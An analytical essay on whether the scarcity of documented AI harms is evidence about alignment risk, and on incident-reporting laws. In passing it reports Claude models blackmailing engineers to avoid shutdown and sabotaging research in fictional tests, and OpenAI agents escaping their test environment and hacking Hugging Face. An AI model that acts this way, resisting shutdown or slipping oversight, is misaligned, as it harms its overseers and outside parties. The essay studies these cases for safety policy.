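A thin record of harms is nearly always some evidence about the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) explains why. The probability someone gives a hypothesis before looking is a weighted average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible result. If finding documented harms would raise that probability, finding none must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

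Yudkowsky's example comes from a congressional hearing in February 1942. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Earl Warren, later governor of California, called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He thought saboteurs were waiting for the right moment. An organised group might wait, but sabotage is even less likely if there are no saboteurs, so its absence was evidence against a conspiracy.

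### A worked example

Suppose that serious alignment risk would have led to about 100 harms from generalization failures so far, that low risk would have led to about 20, and that at most one is on record. These numbers are invented. If harms reach the record independently, the expected number of records λ is the number of harms times the documentation probability, and the chance of seeing no more than one is

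P(0 or 1 records) = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

If each harm has a 1% chance of being documented, the expected number of records is one under serious risk and 0.2 under low risk. The chance of seeing at most one record is then 74% under serious risk and 98% under low risk, a likelihood ratio of about 0.75.

| Documentation probability | Expected records: serious risk / low risk | Chance of a thin record: serious risk / low risk | Likelihood ratio | Probability of serious risk, starting from 50% |
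|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.1 / 0.02 | 99.5% / 99.98% | 0.996 | 49.9% |
| 1% | 1 / 0.2 | 74% / 98% | 0.75 | 43% |
| 5% | 5 / 1 | 4% / 74% | 0.055 | 5% |
| 20% | 20 / 4 | 0.000004% / 9% | 0.0000005 | 0.00005% |

Two people who agree about every entry in the databases and about how many harms each level of risk implies could still reach estimates of 43% and 5% if they disagree about how often harms get documented. Nobody has measured that rate for machine learning. The cough app example gave 0.9%, and the typical reporting rate for drug side effects is about 6%, so both rows are defensible.

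Someone who is unsure between two rows has to average the chances of a thin record and then divide, rather than average the likelihood ratios. With even odds that 1% or 20% of harms reach the record, the chance of a thin record is about 37% under serious risk and 54% under low risk, a ratio of about 0.69. That is close to the ratio for 1% alone. If 20% of harms reached the record, a thin record would be unlikely at either level of risk, so the 20% row adds little to either average.

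On these assumptions, a thin record is much stronger evidence that harms are poorly documented than that the risk is low. Averaged over the two levels of risk, a thin record has an 86% chance if 1% of harms reach the record and a 5% chance if 20% do. Someone who started with even odds on both risk and documentation would lower their probability of serious risk from 50% to 41%, but raise their probability of poor documentation from 50% to 95%.

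The scarcity of documented harms would have different implications for someone who already knew that documentation was good, as it is for robotaxi crashes. But few people base their worries about alignment on robotaxi failures, such as mishandling closed lanes.

### Ordinary errors and wrong goals

In the example, serious alignment risk would already have caused five times as many harms as low risk. This assumption is questionable, because alignment risk mostly concerns goal misgeneralization, whereas a sepsis model that misses patients in a new cancer ward is performing the same task less well.

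The two kinds of failure have a common cause. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, Hadshar (2023) identifies distribution shift as the mechanism behind goal misgeneralization. At the time, researchers had widely documented distribution shift, and nobody knew how to make models reliable on unfamiliar data. Hadshar counts this as a reason to expect goal misgeneralization, since training data that doesn't determine a model's answers in new situations may not determine its goals either.

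As AI systems improve, documented harms from generalization failures could become rarer while alignment risk rises. A more capable model should make fewer ordinary mistakes, such as misdiagnoses, in unfamiliar conditions, but it would also be better at pursuing a wrong goal if it had one.

Testing also removes some wrong goals before anyone is hurt. Hadshar gives the example of a skin cancer model that learned to associate rulers with malignant tumours, because doctors often photograph suspicious growths beside a ruler. Such a model might detect rulers well, but it would do badly on varied photographs and probably never reach patients. Wrong goals that rarely reduce performance are the most likely to survive testing, and they are also less likely to cause the frequent errors that would be recorded in an incident database.

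Another uncertainty is what future failures will look like. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper by Anthropic's alignment researchers, examines whether more capable systems will fail by pursuing wrong goals or by behaving incoherently. The existing record of missed infections and mispriced houses is more relevant if incoherence is the main danger, because future disasters may then resemble today's accidents. It is much less relevant if the main danger is a competent system with the wrong goal.

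This doubt can go into the calculation. Let w be the probability that a serious risk, if there is one, would already have shown up as extra harm. Otherwise the serious risk would appear only in more capable systems, and would have caused the same 20 harms so far as a low risk. If r is the likelihood ratio from the table, the ratio becomes

w × r + (1 − w)

Let w be the probability that a serious alignment risk would cause early harm. However good the reporting, the probability of seeing few documented harms if the risk is serious can't fall below 1 − w. If w is 50% and early harms have a 5% chance of going undocumented, that probability is about 0.53. Assuming few harms would be documented if there were no serious risk, a person who initially thought a serious risk was 50% likely would lower that estimate to about 34%, compared with 5% if every serious risk had to cause early harm.

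| Possibility | Before seeing the record | After seeing it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low risk | 50% | 65% |
| Serious risk that would already have caused extra harm | 25% | 2% |
| Serious risk that appears only in more capable systems | 25% | 33% |

The scarcity of documented harms has almost eliminated one version of serious risk and made the other more likely, while lowering the total risk. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay defend part of Warren's reasoning in the same way. A lack of sabotage makes a disciplined conspiracy more likely relative to a disorganised one, even though it makes a conspiracy of any kind less likely. Someone who looked only at the last row of the table could easily mistake a reassuring observation for an alarming one.

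### Goal misgeneralization in the laboratory

Experiments can help estimate w because they show whether training produces wrong goals in present systems. In one standard example from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. In another, an agent that had learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going there after they moved the cheese.

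Shah and colleagues at DeepMind published another example the same year. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned by following an expert that already knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following the partner, although it lost points for doing so and could observe the losses.

Hadshar found the examples of goal misgeneralization "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". All of them were demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and testing, and Hadshar found no real-world harm. Harm from specification gaming was better documented. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a deployed health care algorithm rated Black patients as less sick than equally ill White patients. It used the predicted cost of care as a stand-in for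 illness, and Black patients' care cost less because they had worse access to it.

The contrast is modest evidence against goal misgeneralization being common in 2023, since harms of both kinds have to pass the same filters. But goal misgeneralization is harder to attribute. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the algorithm's stated target with the patients' health. Showing that a system learned the wrong goal from a correct target requires knowing what it learned. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher whom AI Impacts interviewed for Hadshar's review, said that even the laboratory agents might just be following "the wrong heuristic".

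*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies much more capable systems. It investigates why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down, and considers three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have generalized badly, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about rogue AIs.

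They concluded that a gap in the coverage of safety training was largely responsible. The training had consisted mostly of conversations, whereas the scenarios gave the model tools and let it act on its own. Under this distribution shift, the model remained competent but its good behaviour didn't carry over. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned carefully about how it would serve the goal they had been given. The case is therefore much closer to alignment risk than a misread X-ray is, although it doesn't show that training had given the model a lasting wrong goal.

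Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways of correcting the behaviour. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate across three kinds of fictional scenario: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Extra training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of training text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 22% |
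| Examples of refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same approach with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging because the training conversations looked very different from the test. The model only advised somebody else in them and never had to act itself, yet the training still improved its behaviour on the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

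Training on scenarios like the test was much less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not receive it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. If developers responded to each reported incident by training the model on that one situation, the number of publicly reported incidents could likewise fall while the underlying tendency remained.

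Another experiment shows that the final stage of training may reveal little about a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then put them through identical alignment training. The models could still show different values in new situations. A developer who examined only the last stage could not predict the difference, just as nobody who watched the parcel robot in training could tell whether it was heading to the loading bay or the green lamp.

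Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic write that nobody yet knows how to align superintelligent models. They also caution that their tests cover a limited set of scenarios and that their methods may work less well on more capable models.

Laboratory evidence avoids the documentation problem because the experimenters see every run, but they also choose what to test. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the blackmail exercise was meant "to have something to describe to policymakers". Choosing a dramatic scenario doesn't make the result false, but a 22% rate of misbehaviour in such scenarios gives almost no information about how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use.

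The experiments therefore support the claim that current systems can behave well in training and badly elsewhere, which makes a high w more plausible than it was in 2023. They don't show how many real harms such behavior should have caused by now.

### The scarcity as reassurance

Sceptics can fairly say that the scarcity of documented harms is reassuring at any documentation probability, since every likelihood ratio in the worked example is below 1. They can add Hanania's argument that dangerous technologies usually hurt people soon after their introduction. The scarcity is most reassuring about disasters that kill hundreds of people in one place, because the documentation probability for those is close to 100%. If a theory predicted three such disasters by now, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%.

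Most arguments for serious alignment risk concern systems more capable than those in use, so the absence of a disaster mainly counts against the view that one would have happened by now, which few people hold. A theory might have predicted hundreds of smaller harms by now, but these are much less likely to be documented, so their scarcity in the record is less reassuring.

Yudkowsky's essay argues that the missing fossils creationists cite are weak evidence against evolution, because fossils form rarely and biologists have found plenty of others. When a theory has no positive observations at all, Yudkowsky writes, "it is time to worry" about it. Researchers have observed goal misgeneralization in the laboratory, so the lack of field cases hardly counts against the claim that training can produce it. But there are almost no observations of it causing substantial harm in use, so sceptics are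 right to question the claim that it already does.

The agent incidents of 2026 weaken this criticism but don't eliminate it. The visa applications that a Claude model filed are a plausible case from outside the lab, but they did no real harm and may have resulted from unclear instructions.

### The scarcity as uninformative

Many people who worry about alignment would say they never expected much harm by now. Hadshar reports that several of the six researchers interviewed based their concern only in small part on present-day evidence. One agreed that the capabilities of current systems mattered little to their view. Krakovna tentatively put 60% of the weight on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples. All six worked on existential risk from AI, so their answers show how people with that concern reason but not what AI researchers in general believe.

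Harms might have been scarce because goal misgeneralization requires more consistent pursuit of goals, or more abstract reasoning, than the models of 2023 could manage. Another interviewee, Jacob Hilton, described the familiar story in which an AI told to fetch coffee decides that it must first take over the world. That error requires abstract reasoning, and Hilton noted that nobody had observed a generalization failure so abstract. Hadshar also cites an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents with misspecified goals strayed further from what their designers wanted, sometimes quite suddenly. If goals learned through misgeneralization behave similarly, the scarcity of harms from weak systems is a poor guide to the risk from strong ones.

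If people who consider alignment risk serious and people who consider it low gave the same probability to few harms being documented, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the scarcity favors neither view. Critics object that this makes the theory of serious risk compatible with any record. Such a theory gains no support from the actual record, and it becomes less likely relative to a rival that confidently predicted that record. Suppose people who consider the risk low gave a 90% chance to few documented harms, while people who consider it serious gave 50%. The likelihood ratio for serious risk over low risk is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the scarcity is evidence against serious risk.

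Defenders can reply that a theory about highly capable systems shouldn't have to predict what a sepsis score will do. If so, the present record doesn't count against the theory, but the theory must rest entirely on its other arguments, some of which have consequences for present systems. For instance, if it were extremely hard to convey to an AI what people mean as opposed to what they literally say, chatbots should be much worse at following ordinary requests than they are. People who used that premise should count the chatbots' success against it, whatever they think about more capable systems.

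Some people who expect trouble from AI expect visible failures first. In *lc's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, lc predicts "so many warning shots" that people will grow tired of them. A commenter argues in reply that AI has regularly done strange and harmful things, but has been too incompetent for people to take much notice. The prediction of many warning shots is easier to refute than the prediction of calm, because a long quiet period with capable, widely used agents would count heavily against it.

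It has also become harder to attribute the scarcity to systems having weak goals. When Hadshar wrote, few deployed systems acted on their own for long. By 2026 agents were filing forms, sending emails and breaking into other companies' servers. People who still expect serious failures to come later should say how capable a system must be before they would expect one, and how many they would expect. Otherwise they can treat any year without serious failures as what their theory predicted. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) observes that scientists write down their predictions in advance for this reason.

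### The scarcity as a warning

The boldest interpretation is that the thin record should make people more worried. In its simplest form this repeats Warren's mistake. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* shows what anyone who argues this way has to accept:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of serious risk and a 60% chance that few harms will be documented. If few documented harms would raise their estimate of the risk to 35%, many documented harms would have to lower it to 22.5%, since 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 22.5% = 30%. Hardly anyone would become less worried that AI systems have wrong goals after hundreds of documented injuries.

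The scarcity of documented harms is evidence against serious risk, but it can still be worrying. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer partly by studying crashes. If machine learning failures are seldom recorded, developers lose that feedback, and a serious problem is more likely to persist until it causes a disaster.

As in the worked example, suppose that serious and low risk are equally likely, and that documentation probabilities of 1% and 20% are also equally likely. Suppose too that developers fix a serious problem in time in 80% of cases if documentation is good but only 40% if it is poor, and that a low risk never leads to disaster.

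| Probability of | Before seeing the record | If at most one harm is on record | If two or more are |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious risk | 50% | 41% | 58% |
| Good documentation | 50% | 5% | 87% |
| Disaster | 20% | 24% | 16% |

The thin record makes serious risk less probable, but it makes disaster more probable because it suggests that nobody is learning from failures. This argument satisfies Yudkowsky's rule, but its supporters have to accept the last column, in which a record of many harms raises the probability of serious risk and lowers the probability of disaster. That is reasonable for aviation, where a detailed accident archive suggests that investigators are doing their job.

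The result depends on the invented repair rates. If documentation made no difference and developers fixed 60% of serious problems either way, the thin record would lower the probability of disaster from 20% to 16%. Developers also have other sources of feedback. Anthropic's researchers found and largely corrected the blackmail behaviour before it harmed anyone, because they had tested for it. But by their account, the safety training had missed the problem because it didn't include situations of that kind. A test can miss a problem for the same reason, so records of actual harm are most valuable for failures that nobody thought to test for.

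### Demanding evidence before policy

The same disagreement shapes the debate over regulation. One researcher interviewed for Hadshar's review said the best objection they had heard from "really smart people" was that the evidence is weaker than what governments normally use to evaluate policies, particularly very expensive ones. These critics also argued that anyone who accepted such evidence would have to believe many other strange-sounding claims. The researcher agreed that evidence of this kind is weaker and easier to fake.

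Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the opposing case in a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of evidence-based AI policy. They value evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially those that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries demanded more evidence to delay regulation. They think governments that want evidence-based policy should first make rules that help people find the evidence.

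The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which experts wrote for governments, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The right choice depends on how burdensome the measure is and how likely the harm is.

Suppose that a strict licensing scheme for AI developers is justified only if the probability of serious risk is above 30%, and a modest testing requirement only if it is above 3%. In the original worked example, a documentation probability of 1% leaves the probability of serious risk at 43%, so both measures are justified. If the documentation probability is 5%, the probability of serious risk falls to 5%, and only the testing requirement is justified. If the documentation probability is 20%, neither is. The sceptic's demand for documented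 harms is therefore reasonable where reporting is good but much less so where it is poor, and the demand matters most for burdensome measures.

Better reporting would not settle every case. Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate of serious risk, and half of that risk would appear only in more capable systems. Even a complete record showing no present harm could not lower their estimate below 33%, so the licensing scheme would pass whatever the databases contain. Someone who started at 10% could fall to about 5%, but for them the scheme would fail even before they looked at any incidents. The two would disagree about the starting estimate, which rests largely on the conceptual arguments that the interviewee conceded are weaker evidence.

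## Disclosure rules that would fill the record

Most reporting rules for AI are new, and lawmakers wrote them mainly for disasters. No US law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they decide it is material to investors, and all 50 states have laws about leaks of personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public.

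### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track such incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. This requirement has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine these developers a year later. The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

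Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act concern high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Article 72 comes closest to requiring providers to look for distribution shift, because they must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to a national authority. But EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

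California's law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and death or injury results.
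- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

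New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which aligns some key definitions with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, which its emergency management agency will administer, as KPMG notes in a comparison of the three states.

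The federal government has so far relied on voluntary practices for advanced AI. In October 2026, three agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity published guidance for developers who train and test AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if the event affects nobody outside the company. An event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident is a near miss.

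| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No publication required |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed in practice) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident with a likely link to the system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | No publication required |
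| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| US device reporting | Manufacturers, importers and health facilities | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also malfunctions that could cause either | 30 days for most manufacturers' reports, 5 working days if urgent | Individual reports in the MAUDE database |
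| Federal practices, October 2026 | Developers who choose to | Control incident or near miss | Not binding | No publication required |

Of these systems, only device reporting lets outsiders read individual reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that Californians cannot obtain incident reports through public records requests, and that even the legislators and governor who receive them may see redacted versions. New York's law has a similar exemption, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance.

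SB 53 requires its reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not require the form to cover the cause, so even if every developer complied, the state could have a complete file of incidents without knowing whether any of them was a generalization failure.

### A sepsis model that loses accuracy

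Neither the state laws nor the federal practices would apply to the hypothetical hospital whose sepsis model became less accurate after a cancer ward opened. The state laws cover only frontier models, and a regression or a set of decision trees is far from being one. The federal practices cover agents in training and testing.

That leaves US device reporting, if the FDA regulates the model as a device. A nurse or doctor would have to suspect that the model had contributed to a particular death. Babic and colleagues point out that the system has no way to report concept drift or covariate shift, since neither is an adverse event. They also say that if a tool is merely unhelpful, doctors may start to ignore it without anyone thinking that worth reporting.

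European device law is a little better suited to the problem. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if the increase could change the balance of benefit and risk. A rise in missed sepsis cases might qualify, but someone would have to count the cases to detect it. Article 73 of the AI Act would add little, because for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries to device law. Article 72 would require the manufacturer to monitor the model's performance, but not to publish the results.

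### A driverless car in a closed lane

A robotaxi that enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything falls outside the US crash-reporting order. The state AI laws don't cover the event either, because it harms nobody and involves no attempt to deceive the developer. Article 73 of the European AI Act would not apply directly, because the Act leaves road vehicles to separate vehicle-approval laws.

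Waymo's closed-lane events still reached the public record, largely because of an older rule. A US vehicle maker that concludes its product has a safety defect must describe the defect to the regulator within five working days, even if no one has been hurt. That makes the rule much better suited to distribution shift than crash reporting is. A similar rule for software could require developers to report when a model has become substantially less accurate for some group of people.

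A weakness of this duty is that the manufacturer decides when it has found a defect. The duty works for robotaxis partly because people can easily film a car between traffic cones. A lender could take years to conclude that its credit model had a defect in one region.

### An agent that breaks into another company

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, but California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill by the law's author, Scott Wiener. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener regards the narrower law as a mistake.

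The officials' reading fits the text. The breach injured nobody, and Hugging Face reported access to five customer datasets, not damage on the scale of $1 billion. Deception is the only trigger that does not require actual harm, and it applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference here, because it applies only to events that meet the threshold.

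OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. It is less clear whether it had to. The AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, and a supposedly sealed test that reached the internet doesn't clearly fit either category. GovAI adds that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

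In the United States, state officials used general laws. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California then sued on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests more than 80 times, by the company's own admission to investigators, and that the company had told the public about only 27 of these incidents.

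If those figures are right, OpenAI disclosed at most a third of the incidents it knew about. Estimates of this disclosure rate are rare, and this one is close to the invented 30% in the cough app example. But the figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and the incidents may not all be comparable. Many may have harmed nobody, so the disclosure rate for actual injuries could be quite different.

California also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered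 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The lawsuit may reveal facts that SB 53 did not, but only after the event and for one company. Its fixed penalties could also be small. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so they would owe $400,000 in total if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant. The court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. Under SB 53, a large developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to report a single incident that meets the threshold.

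The federal practices fit the case best. The agents had escaped their test environment before they reached Hugging Face, and that escape alone would probably count as a control incident. But reporting it under these practices would have been voluntary. The White House's AI task force said in October that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, but no statute backs that instruction yet. The task force has put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

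### Which filter to fix first

A disclosure law can cover only harms that someone has already noticed. In the cough app example, 60 of the 1,000 harms are both detected and attributed, and nine enter the record.

| Change to the cough app example | Harms recorded, out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| None | 9 |
| The clinic or company discloses every harm that an investigator has explained | 30 |
| The same, and a database captures every report | 60 |
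| Detection and attribution rates both double, with no new duty to disclose | 36 |
| All four rates double | 144 |

With these invented figures, doubling the detection and attribution rates would add more harms to the record than perfect disclosure would. Disclosure rules matter more where companies already know about their failures, as OpenAI apparently did. Hospitals and lenders probably need help with detection first.

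### Finding the harm

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers of AI devices send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or if the conditions of use have substantially changed. The updates would also cover performance, including whether similar patients receive similar results. The FDA already updates its device database quarterly, so the timetable is realistic.

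Accuracy is much easier to monitor than deaths. MetroHealth, with its 1,850 sepsis cases a year, would have only about a one in six chance of noticing a one-point rise in mortality. Suppose instead that its model's sensitivity fell from 60% to 50% between one quarter and the next. With about 460 cases in each quarter, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 460 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 460) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

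The ten-point fall is about three standard errors, so the hospital would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting it within one quarter. The hospital would still miss cases that nobody had diagnosed, but periodically reviewing randomly chosen records would help find them.

A small hospital with 100 sepsis cases a year could not do this alone, because its quarterly standard error would be about 14 points, larger than the fall it was trying to detect. Small hospitals would have to pool their results, which could hide a shift that affects only one of them.

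The manufacturer can't do this work alone either. Babic and colleagues accept that the patients a device is used on may change without the manufacturer knowing. The hospital knows about changes such as the opening of a cancer ward, and it has the patient outcomes. A sensible rule would require the hospital to report the model's accuracy there and any major changes, and the manufacturer to compare those changes with its training data. Both should report how many patients the model scored, since 20 missed cases among 200 patients and 20 among 20,000 warrant different responses.

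Labels could prevent some failures. If a label states that the developer tested a device only on white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinic that treats young Black women in California has a reason to check the device before using it. Babic and colleagues note that the US health department finalised a rule for such labels on predictive tools in certified record software. But a label describes the population used in testing, so it cannot show whether a particular hospital's patients have since changed.

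### Explaining the harm

Three of GovAI's seven recommendations concern attribution. GovAI recommends rules on what data developers must keep, more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The voluntary federal practices already call for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agent did, and root-cause analysis.

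A rule requiring companies to preserve logs should be the cheapest of these to follow, and it has to come first. Reporting deadlines generally run from discovery, so a 15-day deadline for Anthropic's January intrusion, which the company found in August, would have started only in August. An investigator could still study the intrusion then because the transcript had been kept. A rule that required a report within 72 hours but let companies delete their logs after 30 days would be badly designed, because the logs could be gone before anyone discovered the incident.

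Independent investigators also need access to the training data, or at least a good description of it. Without either, they can establish what an agent did but not whether its training included similar situations. A second California law requires developers to publish information about their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

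Investigators can avoid much of that dispute by examining the data in confidence and publishing only the relevant comparison, for example that children made up 1% of the training images but 20% of the hospital's patients. A company might still object to releasing the 1% figure, but it would be disclosing far less than its whole dataset.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls for a permanent investigation agency that would look for root causes and recommend safety measures. For medical devices, Babic and colleagues want deaths and serious injuries to be independently investigated before anyone files a report. That would prevent errors such as the two deaths wrongly classed under a glucose monitor, but it could delay urgent reports. A provisional report that the investigator later corrects would avoid the delay.

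### Getting people to disclose it

GovAI also recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Either change could have made the Hugging Face breach reportable under SB 53. Near misses are particularly useful for studying generalization failures because there are more of them. If a car enters closed lanes ten times for every crash it has in one, a regulator that collects only crash reports misses most of the evidence about why the car enters them.

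Employees can reveal failures that their employers keep quiet. SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and requires large developers to accept anonymous internal reports. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed eligibility. New York's law instead requires large developers to register and disclose corporate information, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

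SB 53 would give little protection to an engineer who finds that a diagnostic model works badly on children. The danger doesn't meet the law's definition of catastrophic, and the engineer's employer probably isn't a frontier developer. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report violations, but a loss of accuracy may not violate any rule. To protect this engineer, the law would have to cover reports of serious danger to health even when the company has broken no rule.

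The safe harbours GovAI proposes, which would limit the legal consequences of an early and candid report, are harder to design. Lawyers will advise companies to say little if the protection is narrow, but if it is too broad, a company could file a report to escape responsibility for an injury. GovAI suggests testing such arrangements in pilot schemes. Its remaining recommendation would require developers to plan how to fix each failure, have somebody check that they had done so, and let other developers learn from the results.

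### Collecting the reports in one place

CSET argues for combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, people could volunteer others under clear guidelines, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could submit what they had seen. All reports would include the same core facts, with additions for each industry. CSET made the proposal before the states passed their laws, but its warning that separate state rules would produce inconsistent data still applies.

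A common reporting form should include the model version, how much the model was used, and the evidence that the case differed from the training data. The form should accept "unknown" as an answer, because that is more useful than a guess. Each event also needs a single reference number. Otherwise, a hospital, an insurer and a newspaper could create three records of the same injury, which would distort estimates of how many harms are missing from the record.

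*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The report says California must still ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A public database would let researchers outside government check the companies' claims too, but SB 53 provides only for anonymised totals.

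### Lessons from aviation

Aviation shows why near misses are worth sharing. On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

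The Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for reporting aviation safety problems in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

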